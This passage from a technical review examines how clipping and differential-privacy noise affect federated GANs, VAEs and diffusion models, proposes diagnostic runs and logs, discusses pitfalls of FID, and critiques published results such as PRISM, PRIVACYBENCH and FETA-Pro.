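The average can lag too far behind the current weights. At b = 0.999, it trails steadily moving weights by about 1,000 updates, which is a short delay if clients update the average at every training step but a long one if the server updates it once per round. After 2,000 rounds, the random starting weights would still make up 14% of a server-side average with b = 0.999, and 82% with b = 0.9999. Clipping adds to the delay because the weights themselves take longer to reach good values. The lag from averaging follows from the formula, so an operator can calculate it before the run.

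### Federated GANs and private discriminators

In a GAN, only one of the two networks needs to see real images. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* uses this fact in an algorithm called DP-FedAvg-GAN. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current generator and discriminator to a cohort of clients.
2. Each client produces fake images with the generator and trains the discriminator to tell them from its own real images. It clips the change in the discriminator's weights to length C and returns it.
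3. The server averages these changes, adds Gaussian noise and updates the discriminator.
4. The server trains the generator against the new discriminator, using only random inputs and no client data.

The generator needs no noise of its own because of a property of differential privacy called post-processing. Any calculation that uses only a private result has the same privacy guarantee as that result. Information about the real images reaches the generator only through the discriminator, which is already private. Clients therefore never send generator updates, and the server adds noise to fewer weights.

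The researchers tested the algorithm on handwritten letters and digits from 3,400 people, with 10 clients per round for 1,000 rounds. The generated images only had to reveal an app fault that swapped black and white, so they could be rough. With C = 0.1 and z = 0.01, the noise on each weight of the discriminator had a standard deviation of 0.0001. The images clearly showed the fault, but ε was about 10 million, which is too large to provide useful privacy.

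They then calculated what a real deployment would need. With 1,000 clients per round and z = 1, the noise on each weight is still 0.0001, and in a population of two million, ε falls to between 1.5 and 2.4. They did not train a GAN at that scale. The experiment therefore shows that a GAN can learn with this much noise and clipping, but the claim that it can do so with real privacy is an extrapolation.

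Schram, Wang and Liang (2022), in *Using Autoencoders on Differentially Private Federated Learning GANs*, reran the small experiment without the image fault and reached an FID of about 200. The characters were slightly harder to read than without clipping and noise. They then tried to clean up the images with a network trained to remove pixel noise, but FID rose to about 2,500 and a grey film covered the images. They attribute this to a mismatch in noise levels, because they had trained the network for one fixed level. A more basic problem may be that the privacy noise goes into the discriminator's weights, and the resulting faults in the images need not look like pixel noise.

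### The balance between generator and discriminator

Adding noise only to a GAN's discriminator protects privacy efficiently but can destabilize training. The noise slows the discriminator's learning, while the generator trains at full speed on the discriminator's poor feedback. The generator can then end up producing only a few images that the weak discriminator classifies as real.

Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023), in *Private GANs, Revisited*, tested the simple remedy of taking more discriminator steps for each generator step, using pooled data. On MNIST at ε = 10, raising the number from 1 to 50 cut the FID from 205.3 to 18.5 and raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the generated images from 40.3% to 93.0%. The privacy guarantee stayed the same because every run had 450,000 discriminator steps, while the number of generator steps fell from 450,000 to 9,000.

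The best number of discriminator steps depends on the data and the noise. It was about 50 for MNIST and 100 for Fashion-MNIST, and going beyond 50 on MNIST made the results worse. With 10 discriminator steps, the MNIST model performed best after 50,000 training steps, when it had used an ε of only 2.85. By step 150,000, further training had used more of the privacy budget and caused mode collapse, with many of the generated sixes and sevens nearly identical.

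Larger batches, which reduce the noise in the discriminator's gradient, also helped. This supports the explanation that the discriminator was too weak, because batch size affects the discriminator directly. Bie and colleagues trained their models centrally and clipped each example's gradient, so the best ratios may not carry over to federated training.

DP-FedAvg-GAN used one discriminator update per generator update, which its developers found worked well. But they chose this ratio at a noise level of 0.0001 per weight. Stronger noise could require more discriminator updates, each of which takes another round of communication in a federation.

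Clipping could upset the balance between the generator and discriminator even without noise. With C = 0.1, the discriminator can move at most 0.1 per round, or 100 over 1,000 rounds, while the generator trains on the server without such a limit. A low threshold might therefore weaken the discriminator as noise does, but the experiments on DP-FedAvg-GAN do not test clipping separately.

Dockhorn and colleagues argue that diffusion models should withstand DP-SGD better than GANs because they have a single regression loss and learn many small denoising steps instead of one complicated mapping. They tested part of this argument on a toy problem with nine clusters of points, where the diffusion network's output was less sensitive to changes in its input than that of a GAN generator of nearly equal size. They trained both networks without clipping or noise, so the test does not show that this smoothness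 makes training more robust. On MNIST at ε = 1, their diffusion model reached an FID of 23.4, compared with 56.2 for Bie and colleagues' GAN. This is consistent with the argument, but the two methods differ in many other ways. Classifiers trained on the private diffusion model's digits also lost accuracy fairly evenly across most digits, which suggests that the model had not dropped any digit.

### Autoencoders with a shared decoder

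Unlike a GAN, a variational autoencoder (VAE) does not train two competing networks, but its decoder must be able to reconstruct images from the codes its encoder produces. If clients share both networks, clipping and noise affect both. They may also make the decoder rely less on the codes. The KL penalty in the loss could then push all codes towards the same distribution, and the decoder would produce blurry, similar images. This failure, called posterior collapse, also occurs in ordinary VAE training, and whether clipping or noise makes it more common is a guess.

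Generating images requires only the decoder, so clients can keep their encoders local. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* raised this as an open question in 2019, and *DPD-fVAE* put it into practice. Each client trains its own encoder together with the shared decoder, but returns only the decoder's change. This roughly halves the number of weights that the server clips and adds noise to. The updates also have a smaller norm, and the researchers measured a larger difference for bigger networks and more local training.

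The researchers tested clipping and noise separately, which few studies of generative models do. With clipping alone, at C = 0.2, the shared-decoder model did much better than the fully shared one. With noise alone, at a standard deviation of 0.05, the shared-decoder model's images were still fairly clear, while the fully shared model's had deteriorated more. The researchers judged both tests by eye and reported no FID for them.

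In another test, each client ran DP-SGD on its own images at ε = 10. The fully shared model failed to converge, while the shared-decoder model generated good digits. Both used the same settings, so the fully shared model might have learned with a higher clipping threshold or a different learning rate. A threshold can therefore work for one way of dividing a network and be too low for another.

Keeping the encoders private can lower sample quality even without clipping or noise. On Fashion-MNIST, the model that shared only its decoder had an FID of 73.3, much worse than the fully shared model's 44.6, although on MNIST it was slightly better (25.3 compared with 30.6). With non-IID data, private encoders could drift further apart and send the decoder conflicting codes, but both comparisons used data distributed evenly across clients, so they do not test this.

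### Why a classifier may survive the same settings

A classifier has an advantage over all three kinds of generator because it only needs the right label to score highest. Suppose it gives "cat" a score of 4 and "dog" a score of 1. Damage that shifts each score by up to 1.4 changes neither the answer nor the accuracy. A generator has no such margin, because any change in its output changes the image, and faults in texture or variety that would not affect a label can worsen FID.

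Raising the noise multiplicity K from 1 to 32 lowered the FID on MNIST from 76.9 to 34.8, but it raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the generated images by less than three percentage points. Even the poor images showed enough of each digit's shape for the classifier to learn the labels.

Private training is not always easier for classifiers. Dockhorn and colleagues trained a convolutional classifier on real MNIST digits with DP-SGD at ε = 1 and reached 88.2% accuracy. The same kind of classifier, trained without noise on digits from their private generator, reached 95.3%. For logistic regression, which has far fewer parameters, direct private training was more accurate at every privacy level on both datasets. The classifier's advantage therefore comes at least partly from how accuracy is measured rather than from how well the network learns.

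A clipping threshold (C) or noise level (z) that leaves a classifier's accuracy intact is weak evidence that a generator trained with the same setting will produce good images. A fair test would be to train a classifier and a generator of similar size on the same clients with the same C and z, then compare the rise in each model's loss, as well as the classifier's accuracy and the generator's FID.

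## Finding out why a run produces poor images

A federated generator can produce poor images because of clipping, noise, differences between clients, an attack or too little training. The final FID can be the same in every case. The most direct way to tell these causes apart is to repeat the training with the defences switched on one at a time.

### Four runs in order

1. Train with neither clipping nor noise.
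2. Train with clipping only.
3. Train with noise only, at the same standard deviation per weight as in the planned run.
4. Train with both.

All four runs should use the same starting weights, division of data, cohorts, number of rounds and random seeds. Like the trial run for choosing C, they need trusted clients or public data, because only the last run can give a privacy guarantee. If the first run already produces poor images, the main problem is in the federated training, and the operator should fix that before testing the defences.

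Confirming a small gap in scores between runs takes more than one seed. In Gan and colleagues' attack experiments, scores varied enough between seeds that a 5-point gap between two single runs could be chance.

Clipping and noise can together ruin a run even when each seems harmless alone. Suppose the average update has length 8 and the noise has length 4, so the noise is half as long as the update. If clipping at C = 1 shortens the average update to 1, the same noise is four times as long as the update. Raising C does not help as long as clipping still shortens every update, because the noise grows in proportion to C. The operator instead needs more clients per round, a smaller model or a lower noise multiplier.

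### What to log

| Measurement | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Share of updates that exceed C, by client | A low threshold, or one that mostly affects a few clients |
| Update length before and after clipping | How much of each update clipping removes |
| Noise length divided by the length of the average clipped update | Too much noise |
| Length of the average update divided by the average update length | Clients whose updates cancel out |
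| Validation loss by timestep | Damage that the average loss hides |
| FID every ten rounds or so | Slow, stalled or unstable training |
| FID of the raw weights and of their moving average (EMA) | Noisy weights, or an average that lags behind |

The cancellation ratio in the fourth row is 1 if all updates are identical. If n updates have equal length and are at right angles, it is 1/√n, or about 0.45 for five clients. A value below 1/√n means that some clients' updates point in partly opposite directions.

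At high timesteps, the input is almost pure noise, so a network can predict the noise fairly well by copying its input. Even a weak model therefore has a small loss there, and serious damage may barely change the overall average. Dividing the loss in each band of timesteps by the undefended run's loss in the same band shows the damage. Both models should be evaluated on the same images and noise draws.

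If the EMA weights produce much better images than the raw weights, the raw weights are probably fluctuating, which is consistent with too much noise or unstable training. If the raw weights produce better images, the EMA is probably lagging behind them.

### Patterns to expect

These patterns follow from how each cause works. No published experiment appears to have tested all of them on a federated image generator.

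| Cause | Comparison of runs | Signs in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold too low | Both clipped runs are poor, and the noise-only run is better | Clipping shortens nearly all updates, round after round |
| Too much noise | Both noisy runs are poor, and the clipping-only run is good | Noise is much longer than the signal, and the loss may rise from the start |
| Differences between clients | The undefended run is already poor, but improves with evenly divided data | Updates cancel out, FID fluctuates, and classes are missing or blended |
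| Attack | Runs with trusted clients are good, but the live run is poor | Quality drops suddenly, or one client's updates are unusually long |

If the threshold seems too low, the operator should continue the clipped run for more rounds. If FID keeps falling, training is probably just slow. If FID stays flat while the updates still have large norms before clipping, the clients' updates may be pointing in opposing directions, and more rounds will not help. The operator should then resume from the last checkpoint with a higher C and check which clients' losses improve.

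If noise seems to be the cause, the operator can double the cohort at the same z and C, or lower the server learning rate, and see whether the images improve.

Fluctuations between rounds can come from client sampling as well as from noise. *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity* (2026) found that accuracy swung more from round to round as client data became less alike, because each round used a different subset of clients. If the swings shrink when every client takes part in every round, client sampling was probably causing them.

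An attack is harder to confirm, because an honest client with rare images may also send the longest updates, and secure aggregation hides the length of each client's update. Gan and colleagues' results showed that a good FID does not rule out an attack.

### When federation alone fails

Plain federated averaging can produce poor diffusion models even with no defence or attacker. *Diffusion Federated Dataset* attributes unstable training to the models' many parameters and to differences between clients, and its method avoids averaging. Each client trains its own diffusion model, and the server refines random images step by step using the local models' outputs.

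Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning with Diffusion Models for Privacy-Sensitive Vision Tasks*, measured how much quality plain averaging can lose. Their standard run had ten clients with uneven data, 300 rounds and five passes through the local data per round. They changed one setting at a time:

| CIFAR-10 run, without clipping or noise | FID |
|---|---|
| Centralised training | 10.30 |
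| Standard federated run | 21.42 |
| More evenly divided data | 20.57 |
| More unevenly divided data | 25.40 |
| 50 clients, 10 of them per round | 48.69 |
| One local pass per round instead of five | 79.79 |

The last score is almost the same as the 80.82 that Gan and colleagues reported under norm clipping, but its likely cause is too little training, since the clients made 300 passes through their data instead of 1,500. An FID near 80 on CIFAR-10 is therefore not enough to identify clipping as the cause.

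Too little training may also explain part of the other gaps. With 50 clients, each had about a fifth as many images, so it took about 10 optimiser steps per round instead of 50. The centralised model made as many passes through the data as the standard federated run but took about 147,000 sequential steps, compared with 15,000 for each federated client. Papers should therefore report both passes and steps for a centralised baseline.

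*Federated Learning for Diffusion Models* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports CIFAR-10 scores between 25.4 and 39.3 for plain averaging with 100 clients, depending on how the data was divided and how many clients took part. The scores improved to between 16.4 and 22.3 when the server trained the averaged model further on synthetic images that approximated the pooled data. This suggests that differences between clients caused part of the loss in quality, although the server's extra training may also have helped.

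Federated training can also worsen a GAN's images. In *Parameter-Efficient and Personalized Federated Training of Generative Models at the Edge* (2025), a GAN reached an FID of 25.8 with centralised training but 52.9 with federated averaging, when each client effectively had data from only one or two classes. Its images often showed mode collapse or mixed features from different classes.

Uneven data do not always cause failure. De Goede and colleagues found federated diffusion training robust to differences in clients' labels and dataset sizes. *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (2026) describes the effect of uneven data on federated averaging as not fully settled. It cites a proof that clients drift apart even when every client uses all its data at every step, and other proofs that averaging can still converge under certain assumptions. An undefended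 run with the planned clients is therefore a better guide than these results.

### Classifiers can fail in the same way

Image classifiers can also stop learning under federation and differential privacy. Obiefuna, Oyeneye and colleagues (2026), in *PRIVACYBENCH*, trained classifiers on brain scans with four classes and skin lesions with eight. Their federation had three clients with very uneven data and lasted five rounds. They set both the noise multiplier and the clipping threshold to 1. These are the accuracies of ResNet18, which has 11.7 million parameters:

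| Training | Brain scans | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 98% | 83% |
| Federated | 98% | 81% |
| Centralised with differential privacy | 57% | 62% |
| Federated with differential privacy | 13% | 18% |
| Uniform guessing | 25% | 12.5% |

The failure was visible after one round on the brain scans, when validation accuracy was 19% with differential privacy and 81% without it. The private run continued for all five rounds and took almost four hours, compared with 11 minutes for the ordinary federated run. A check after the first or second round would have saved most of that time.

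Obiefuna and colleagues' federated model reached 98% without differential privacy, so its signal was strong enough to learn from. They nonetheless conclude that federation and differential privacy are fundamentally incompatible, arguing that uneven data and limited local training weaken the signal, and that noise designed for centralised training then overwhelms it.

The small cohort is a simpler explanation. If the server adds the noise to the sum of three updates, the noise is √11,700,000 / 3, or about 1,140, times as long as the largest possible signal. With about 3,400 clients, they would be the same length. Google also trained keyboard models successfully with thousands of phones per round, which contradicts a general incompatibility.

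Their other results also weaken the claim, because differential privacy could fail without federation, and combining the two did not always destroy all learning. A vision transformer trained centrally with differential privacy had a Matthews correlation of 0.00 on the brain scans, so its predictions were unrelated to the true labels. One federated transformer with noise added by the clients kept 48% accuracy on both datasets, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.26.

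The logged loss also casts doubt on how much noise the model received. During the private ResNet18 run, the loss stayed between 1.41 and 1.45, close to the 1.39 of a model that gives all four classes equal probability. Noise with a standard deviation of one third on every weight would more likely make the model confidently wrong and the loss much higher. The paper also gives a formula that divides the noise by ε, although z and the number of rounds already determine ε. Anyone reusing the benchmark should measure the noise the code adds.

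The benchmark compares centralised training, federation, differential privacy and their combination, which helps show whether federation is at fault. But it has no run with clipping alone or noise alone, so it cannot separate their effects.

### How FID can mislead

Before comparing runs, the operator should compute the FID between two sets of real images, using the planned sample size and software. The result is roughly the score that sampling error alone produces. For CIFAR-10, Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, obtained 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. Using the same sample size for every run helps but does not fully remove bias from the comparison, because the bias also depends on the model (*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, 2026). Resizing the images differently can shift the score by several more points.

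The sampler and the reference set can reverse a comparison. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with the same diffusion model, using from 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally improved a separate score of image quality. FID also improved when the reference images were faces, but it got worse with the more varied COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet collections. All four diagnostic runs should therefore use the same sampler, number of steps and reference set.

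FID is also less reliable for images unlike the ImageNet photographs that its Inception network was trained on. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that FID underrates diffusion models even on human faces, and medical scans and greyscale digits are less like ImageNet than faces are. When Tun and colleagues trained on 2,482 lung CT scans, the FID was 48.17 for the centralised model and 134.98 for the federated one, yet they judged that the images could look similar. No medical expert had assessed the images, so it is unclear whether the gap in FID reflected a clinically important difference.

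Very low scores no longer guarantee realistic images. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that real ImageNet validation images score 1.68 against the training set, while several generators score below 1.5 with images that people can still tell from real ones. Chen optimised visual noise to match the mean and covariance of real images' features. With 512 images per set, the noise scored 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by real images. A defended run is unlikely to produce such images by accident, but the example shows why the operator should always look at samples.

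### Separating blur from missing images

FID combines poor image quality and missing variety in one number, while precision and recall measure them separately. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real images in feature space, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. A generated image usually counts as close to a real one if it lies within the distance from that real image to its k-th nearest real neighbour, and recall uses the same rule with the two sets swapped.

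Suppose 30% of the real photographs show night scenes, and a generator makes excellent daytime images but no night scenes. Its precision could be near 1, but its recall would be at most about 0.7. A generator that blurs everything would have low precision. Low recall in a clipped run would be consistent with a clipping threshold that suppresses clients with unusual images. The operator could check this by computing recall for each class.

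Precision and recall also depend on the features and sample size, so they need the same fixed protocol as FID. For greyscale digits, *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026) reports both with k = 3, alongside FID and the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which avoids FID's sample-size bias. The paper uses 10,000 generated images per seed and a fixed reference set of the same size.

Several newer measures could supplement FID:

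- MIND, from Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, compares sorted feature values along many random directions. With 5,000 images it can replace FID with 50,000, which makes frequent checks during training cheaper.
- Chen's ZID tests whether real and generated images differ by more than chance and can indicate whether the generated images vary too little or too much.
- Yang and colleagues' FDr divides a generator's Fréchet distance by that of real validation images and averages the result over several feature extractors.

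Lee and Pak found that the choice of reference set still mattered when they replaced FID with KID or used a newer feature extractor.

Diagnosis is also harder in a live federation because the real images stay with the clients. Each client could compute an FID on its own images and send only the score, but averaging these scores can favour the wrong model. Suppose two clients hold equal numbers of images, described by a single feature with a mean of −3 at one client, 3 at the other, and a standard deviation of 1 at both. Generator A reproduces both groups, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is √10. Generator B produces only blends, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but gets the better average FID because its standard deviation matches each client's.

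| | FID for each client | FID for the pooled data |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A, both groups | 13.7 | 0 |
| Generator B, blends | 9.0 | 4.7 |

The clients' average score is better for the blends, even though generator A matches the pooled data exactly. Wang, Farnia and colleagues (2023) proved in *Consistent Distributed Ranking of Generative Models via Kernel Distances* that no way of combining the clients' FIDs can always recover the pooled ranking. The average of the clients' KIDs, weighted by each client's number of images, does recover it, because this average differs from the pooled KID by the same amount for every generator. If the federation promises differential privacy, the clients must also protect these scores, which they compute from private images.

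## Sample quality lost in published experiments

The simplest way to measure how much differential privacy reduces sample quality is to train the same generator with and without it. Few papers on federated image generators report scores for both. *PRISM* (Seo, Han and Yoo, 2025) gives the fullest comparison, using a generator trained across ten clients with non-IID data.

Two studies show the effect of noise in centralised training. Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions*, raised the noise in DP-SGD step by step for three types of generator. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Easy to Hard++*, developed FETA-Pro and compared it with seven other methods of private training from scratch.

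| Generator and data | Training | Unit of protection | ε | FID without DP | FID with DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, MNIST | Federated | One image (implied) | 9.8 | 9.7 | 34.2 |
| PRISM, Fashion-MNIST | Federated | One image (implied) | 9.8 | 32.8 | 67.2 |
| PRISM, CelebA | Federated | One image (implied) | 9.8 | 21.9 | 39.8 |
| DP-FedAvg-GAN, CelebA | Federated | Not stated | 9.8 | Not reported | 222.8 |
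| GS-WGAN, CelebA | Federated | Not stated | 9.8 | Not reported | 229.0 |
| VAE, 100 MNIST images | Central | One image | No formal value | 28.0 | 169.0 |
| GAN, 100 MNIST images | Central | One image | No formal value | 50.0 | 94.9 |
| DDPM, 100 MNIST images | Central | One image | No formal value | 66.9 | 182.8 |
| FETA-Pro, CelebA | Central | One image | 10 | 7.0 | 20.0 |
| FETA-Pro, CelebA | Central | One image | 1 | 7.0 | 48.0 |
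| FETA-Pro, CIFAR-10 | Central | One image | 10 | Not reported | 69.0 |
| FETA-Pro, CIFAR-10 | Central | One image | 1 | Not reported | 120.4 |

Scores are comparable only within one experiment, because the experiments use different networks, numbers of training images and evaluation methods. None of the experiments clips client updates without adding noise, so their results cannot confirm or explain the FID of 80.82 for the clipped diffusion model.

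### A mask over random weights

PRISM never changes the weights of its generator. All clients start from the same random network and learn only which weights to keep and which to set to zero. The method relies on the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network already contains a smaller network that performs well. Each round has five steps:

1. Each client downloads a score for every weight. A sigmoid function turns the score into a probability of keeping that weight.
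2. The client adjusts the scores over 100 local steps, so that the generated images resemble its own. The loss compares the mean and covariance of image features, which come from a classifier pretrained on ImageNet.
3. The client adds Gaussian noise to each probability and forces the result into the range from 0.1 to 0.9.
4. For every weight it draws a 1 or a 0 with that probability, and it sends only this binary mask to the server.
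5. The server averages the masks and mixes the average with the previous probabilities.

Seo and colleagues call the third step clipping, but it limits each probability separately and has little in common with norm clipping. The mask also limits the damage from noise, because a weight in PRISM either keeps its original value or becomes zero, whereas noise can push an ordinary weight to any value.

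The guarantee seems to cover single images, since the paper describes it as limiting the contribution of individual data points. Clients add the noise before sending anything, so it should also protect them from the server. The amount of noise depends on Δ, the furthest one image can move a client's vector of probabilities. At ε = 9.8 and δ = 0.00001, the paper's formula sets the standard deviation of the noise to about half of Δ.

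The algorithm has no step that limits Δ. In the worst case, one image could move a million probabilities from 0 to 1, which gives Δ = 1,000. Noise with a standard deviation of about 500 would then make almost every mask entry a coin toss. PRISM learned to make recognisable images, so the actual noise must have been far smaller, and the paper does not explain what justifies the smaller value. In addition, the standard proof of the formula covers only ε below 1. The stated ε of 9.8 is therefore doubtful, and a sound guarantee at that level may reduce quality more than the experiment measured.

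### Separating the cost of privacy from the cost of federation

Seo and colleagues also trained PRISM on pooled data without DP, so the loss in sample quality can be split into two parts. In the federated runs, the images were sorted by class and divided into 40 blocks, and each client held four. For CelebA, each client held faces of only one gender.

| Dataset | FID on pooled data | Rise from federation | Further rise from DP |
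|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.8 | 3.9 | 24.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5.5 | 27.3 | 34.4 |
| CelebA | 19.2 | 2.7 | 17.9 |

DP reduced sample quality more than federation did on all three datasets, although the two effects were fairly close on Fashion-MNIST. The small effect of federation on CelebA is unsurprising, because the faces in different clients' data differ in gender but share most other features, such as hair colour and glasses.

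DP raised FID more when the labels were more unevenly divided. With an extreme split, it raised FID by 39 points on MNIST and 64 on Fashion-MNIST, but still by only 18 on CelebA. Adding clients without enlarging the cohort did not help much. With 50 clients, ten of whom took part in each round, FID on MNIST rose from 14.3 to 34.7.

Shorter training may explain part of the drop in sample quality. Seo and colleagues limited the number of rounds to stay within the privacy budget, but they do not report how many rounds the private runs lasted. If the private runs stopped early, the comparison reflects less training as well as noise.

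Removing the server's mixing step raised FID by 15 to 20 points in the runs with DP but by only 2 to 6 in those without it. The step gives the new average a weight, λ, that depends on how much the global mask has changed since the last round. This weight shrinks as training settles, so the step works like a falling server learning rate. The larger increase with DP fits the idea that mixing averages out some of the noise from separate rounds.

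The CelebA result is less certain than the others. With DP, FID was 49.0 when the data were evenly divided and 39.8 when they were not, although one would expect uneven data to give the worse (higher) score. Changing how the server measures the difference between masks raised the second score to 51.2 and barely changed the first. The 39.8 may be from an unusually good run, and DP could actually worsen FID by nearer 30 points than 18. On MNIST, three random seeds with evenly divided data gave scores within half a point of one another, but the paper has no repeated runs for CelebA.

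Precision and recall show that DP damages different things on different datasets:

| PRISM, non-IID data | Precision without DP | Precision with DP | Recall without DP | Recall with DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| CelebA | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

On Fashion-MNIST, almost all the loss was in the realism of individual images. On CelebA, recall fell by more than half, and the private generator covered only about 7% of the real faces. The generator trained without DP also covered few of them.

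### Why the federated GANs scored so badly

The two GAN methods in the main table, DP-FedAvg-GAN and GS-WGAN, failed almost completely on CelebA. Their recall was below 0.001, so they reproduced almost none of the variety in the real faces. DP-FedAvg-GAN adds noise to the discriminator's weights, while GS-WGAN adds it to the signal that the generator receives from the discriminator.

Federation alone is unlikely to have caused the loss of sample quality. A third method, MD-GAN, reached an FID of 18.9 and a recall of 0.64 on the same division of CelebA without DP. It scored better than standard PRISM, so uneven data do not prevent a federated GAN from learning faces. But MD-GAN is a different algorithm, and the two private methods were not run without noise, so the experiment cannot show how much DP reduced their sample quality.

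The baselines may also have had to meet a stricter privacy requirement. DP-FedAvg-GAN was designed to hide everything one client holds, which takes a lot of noise when there are only ten clients. The paper gives all methods the same ε and δ but does not state whether they protect the same unit of data. PRISM also benefits from a classifier pretrained on ImageNet.

Tuning explains some of the gap on MNIST. GS-WGAN scored 338.7 in the main comparison, where its default learning rates made training diverge. It scored 96.2 with a generator learning rate ten times lower. None of the other four settings improved on DP-FedAvg-GAN's default score of 153.9. Seo and colleagues did not report such a search for CelebA. They also did not vary the number of discriminator steps, which made a large difference to private GANs in experiments by Bie and colleagues.

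PRISM is better evidence about masks than about diffusion models. Seo and colleagues replaced its loss with the DDPM loss in one test on MNIST without DP, but the images were slightly noisy and the paper gives no FID for them. The paper also reports no CIFAR-10 result with DP. Without DP, standard PRISM had an FID of 61.1 on CIFAR-10, and a version that sends exact probabilities for some layers had an FID of 35.5. Reducing an update to zeros and ones can therefore lower sample quality a lot, even without privacy noise.

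### Noise in centralised training

Arroyo Galende and colleagues used 100 MNIST images, ten per digit, to imitate a field where data are scarce, such as medicine. They ran each setting with three random seeds. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to the clipped gradients.

| Generator | σ = 0 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 28.0 | 108.5 | 138.0 | 154.9 | 169.0 |
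| GAN | 50.0 | 61.9 | 81.6 | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| DDPM | 66.9 | 109.0 | 139.4 | 165.5 | 182.8 |

The VAE had the best FID without noise and lost the most sample quality. More than half of that drop came between σ = 0 and σ = 0.1. That step may have introduced clipping as well as noise, because the paper describes training at σ = 0 as ordinary gradient descent. The later steps change only the noise. Between σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.4, FID rose by 74 points for the DDPM, 61 for the VAE and 33 for the GAN.

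Only the discriminator received noise in the GAN, while the whole network did in the other two models, and Arroyo Galende and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the GAN's better results. Without noise, the GAN produced only a few kinds of image. A little noise restored some variety, probably by stopping the discriminator from memorising the 100 training images.

Memorisation may also have improved the scores at σ = 0, because a generator that copies real digits can have a good FID. All three models produced many images close to a rare training digit, the VAE most of all, so some of the quality lost to noise may have been copying that DP is supposed to prevent. Ponomareva and colleagues warn against the common belief that synthetic data are inherently private, because generators can produce near-copies of their training data.

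The study reports no formal ε. It trained one model on data containing one image of a zero and another on data with no zeros, then estimated how much more often the first model generated images close to that zero. It estimated almost no leakage at σ = 0.15, but the test covers only one chosen image, and a DP guarantee must hold for every possible image. The paper also omits the clipping threshold and batch size. If σ = 0.4 is the noise multiplier z, a single step on the full dataset would give an ε of about 15 at δ = 0.00001, and the many further steps in training would raise it.

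On medical images, adding noise changed how the models ranked. With 110 abdominal scans, the VAE and DDPM had FIDs of about 50 without noise and the GAN about 175, but the GAN held up best with noise. With 40 retinal scans, the VAE again went from the best score to the worst. Pixel-level measures can miss this loss of quality. On MNIST, the VAE's peak signal-to-noise ratio improved slightly as noise increased, because blurry images have smaller pixel errors.

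### Private training from scratch at ε = 1 and ε = 10

Gong and colleagues show more clearly what private training can achieve with full datasets. They followed the protocol of *DPImageBench* (2025), which uses the same network sizes for similar methods, generates 60,000 images per evaluation and sets δ based on dataset size. The privacy guarantees apply to individual training images.

FETA-Pro trains a diffusion model in three stages. The model first learns from blurry averages of many training images, with noise added for privacy. It then learns from images made by a small auxiliary generator, which matches a noisy summary of the textures and edges in the real data. Finally, it trains on the real images with DP-SGD. At ε = 1 on MNIST, the first two stages used about 3% of the privacy budget.

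These are the FIDs of four methods that use no public images:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | CIFAR-10, ε = 10 | CelebA, ε = 1 | CelebA, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with a private discriminator | 187.5 | 138.7 | 112.5 | 31.7 |
| Diffusion model of Dockhorn and colleagues | 206.4 | 110.1 | 153.9 | 28.8 |
| DP-FETA, with blurry averages only | 139.8 | 95.3 | 60.2 | 24.8 |
| FETA-Pro | 120.4 | 69.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 |

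On these two datasets, the GAN outperformed the plain diffusion model at ε = 1 but did worse at ε = 10. This partly agrees with Arroyo Galende and colleagues' finding that GANs tolerate strong noise better. However, the diffusion model did better at both privacy levels on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so the GAN's advantage under strong noise does not hold on every dataset.

FETA-Pro's early stages helped most when privacy was strict. On CelebA, they lowered the plain diffusion model's FID by 106 points at ε = 1 and by 9 at ε = 10. DP-SGD is very noisy at ε = 1. With the MNIST settings (a noise multiplier of about 15, 3.8 million parameters and batches of 4,096), the norm of the noise is about seven times the maximum norm of the averaged clipped gradient.

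CIFAR-10 remains much harder than CelebA. It has fewer than a third as many training images, so the same ε requires more noise. Its ten classes also have less in common than faces do. In *DPImageBench*, the plain diffusion model had a precision of 0.59 but a recall of 0.04 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, so the main problem was that its samples lacked variety.

Gong and colleagues trained FETA-Pro without noise on four datasets. CIFAR-10 was not one of them, so its FID of 69.0 has no noise-free baseline. They do not say whether they kept clipping on in the noise-free runs. If they did, the rise in FID from 7.0 to 20.0 on CelebA measures the effect of noise alone. On Fashion-MNIST, FID rose from 5.7 without noise to 11.6 at ε = 10 and 27.8 at ε = 1.

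The CelebA scores are for 32 × 32 pixel images. *DP-SAPF* (2026) notes that other studies also shrank the dataset to this size, which makes the task easier. At ε = 10, FETA-Pro's FID rose to 72.7 at 64 × 64 pixels and 146.3 at 128 × 128. A score of 20.0 at 32 × 32 is therefore a poor guide to the quality of larger private images.

Small differences between methods should be treated with caution. At ε = 10 on CIFAR-10, DP-FETA scored 114.0 in *DPImageBench* but 95.3 in the later paper, although both used the same benchmark software. That 19-point difference is not much smaller than FETA-Pro's lead of 26. Gong and colleagues also exclude the privacy loss from tuning when they report ε, which they say is usual in this field.

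### Why images with a poor FID can still be useful

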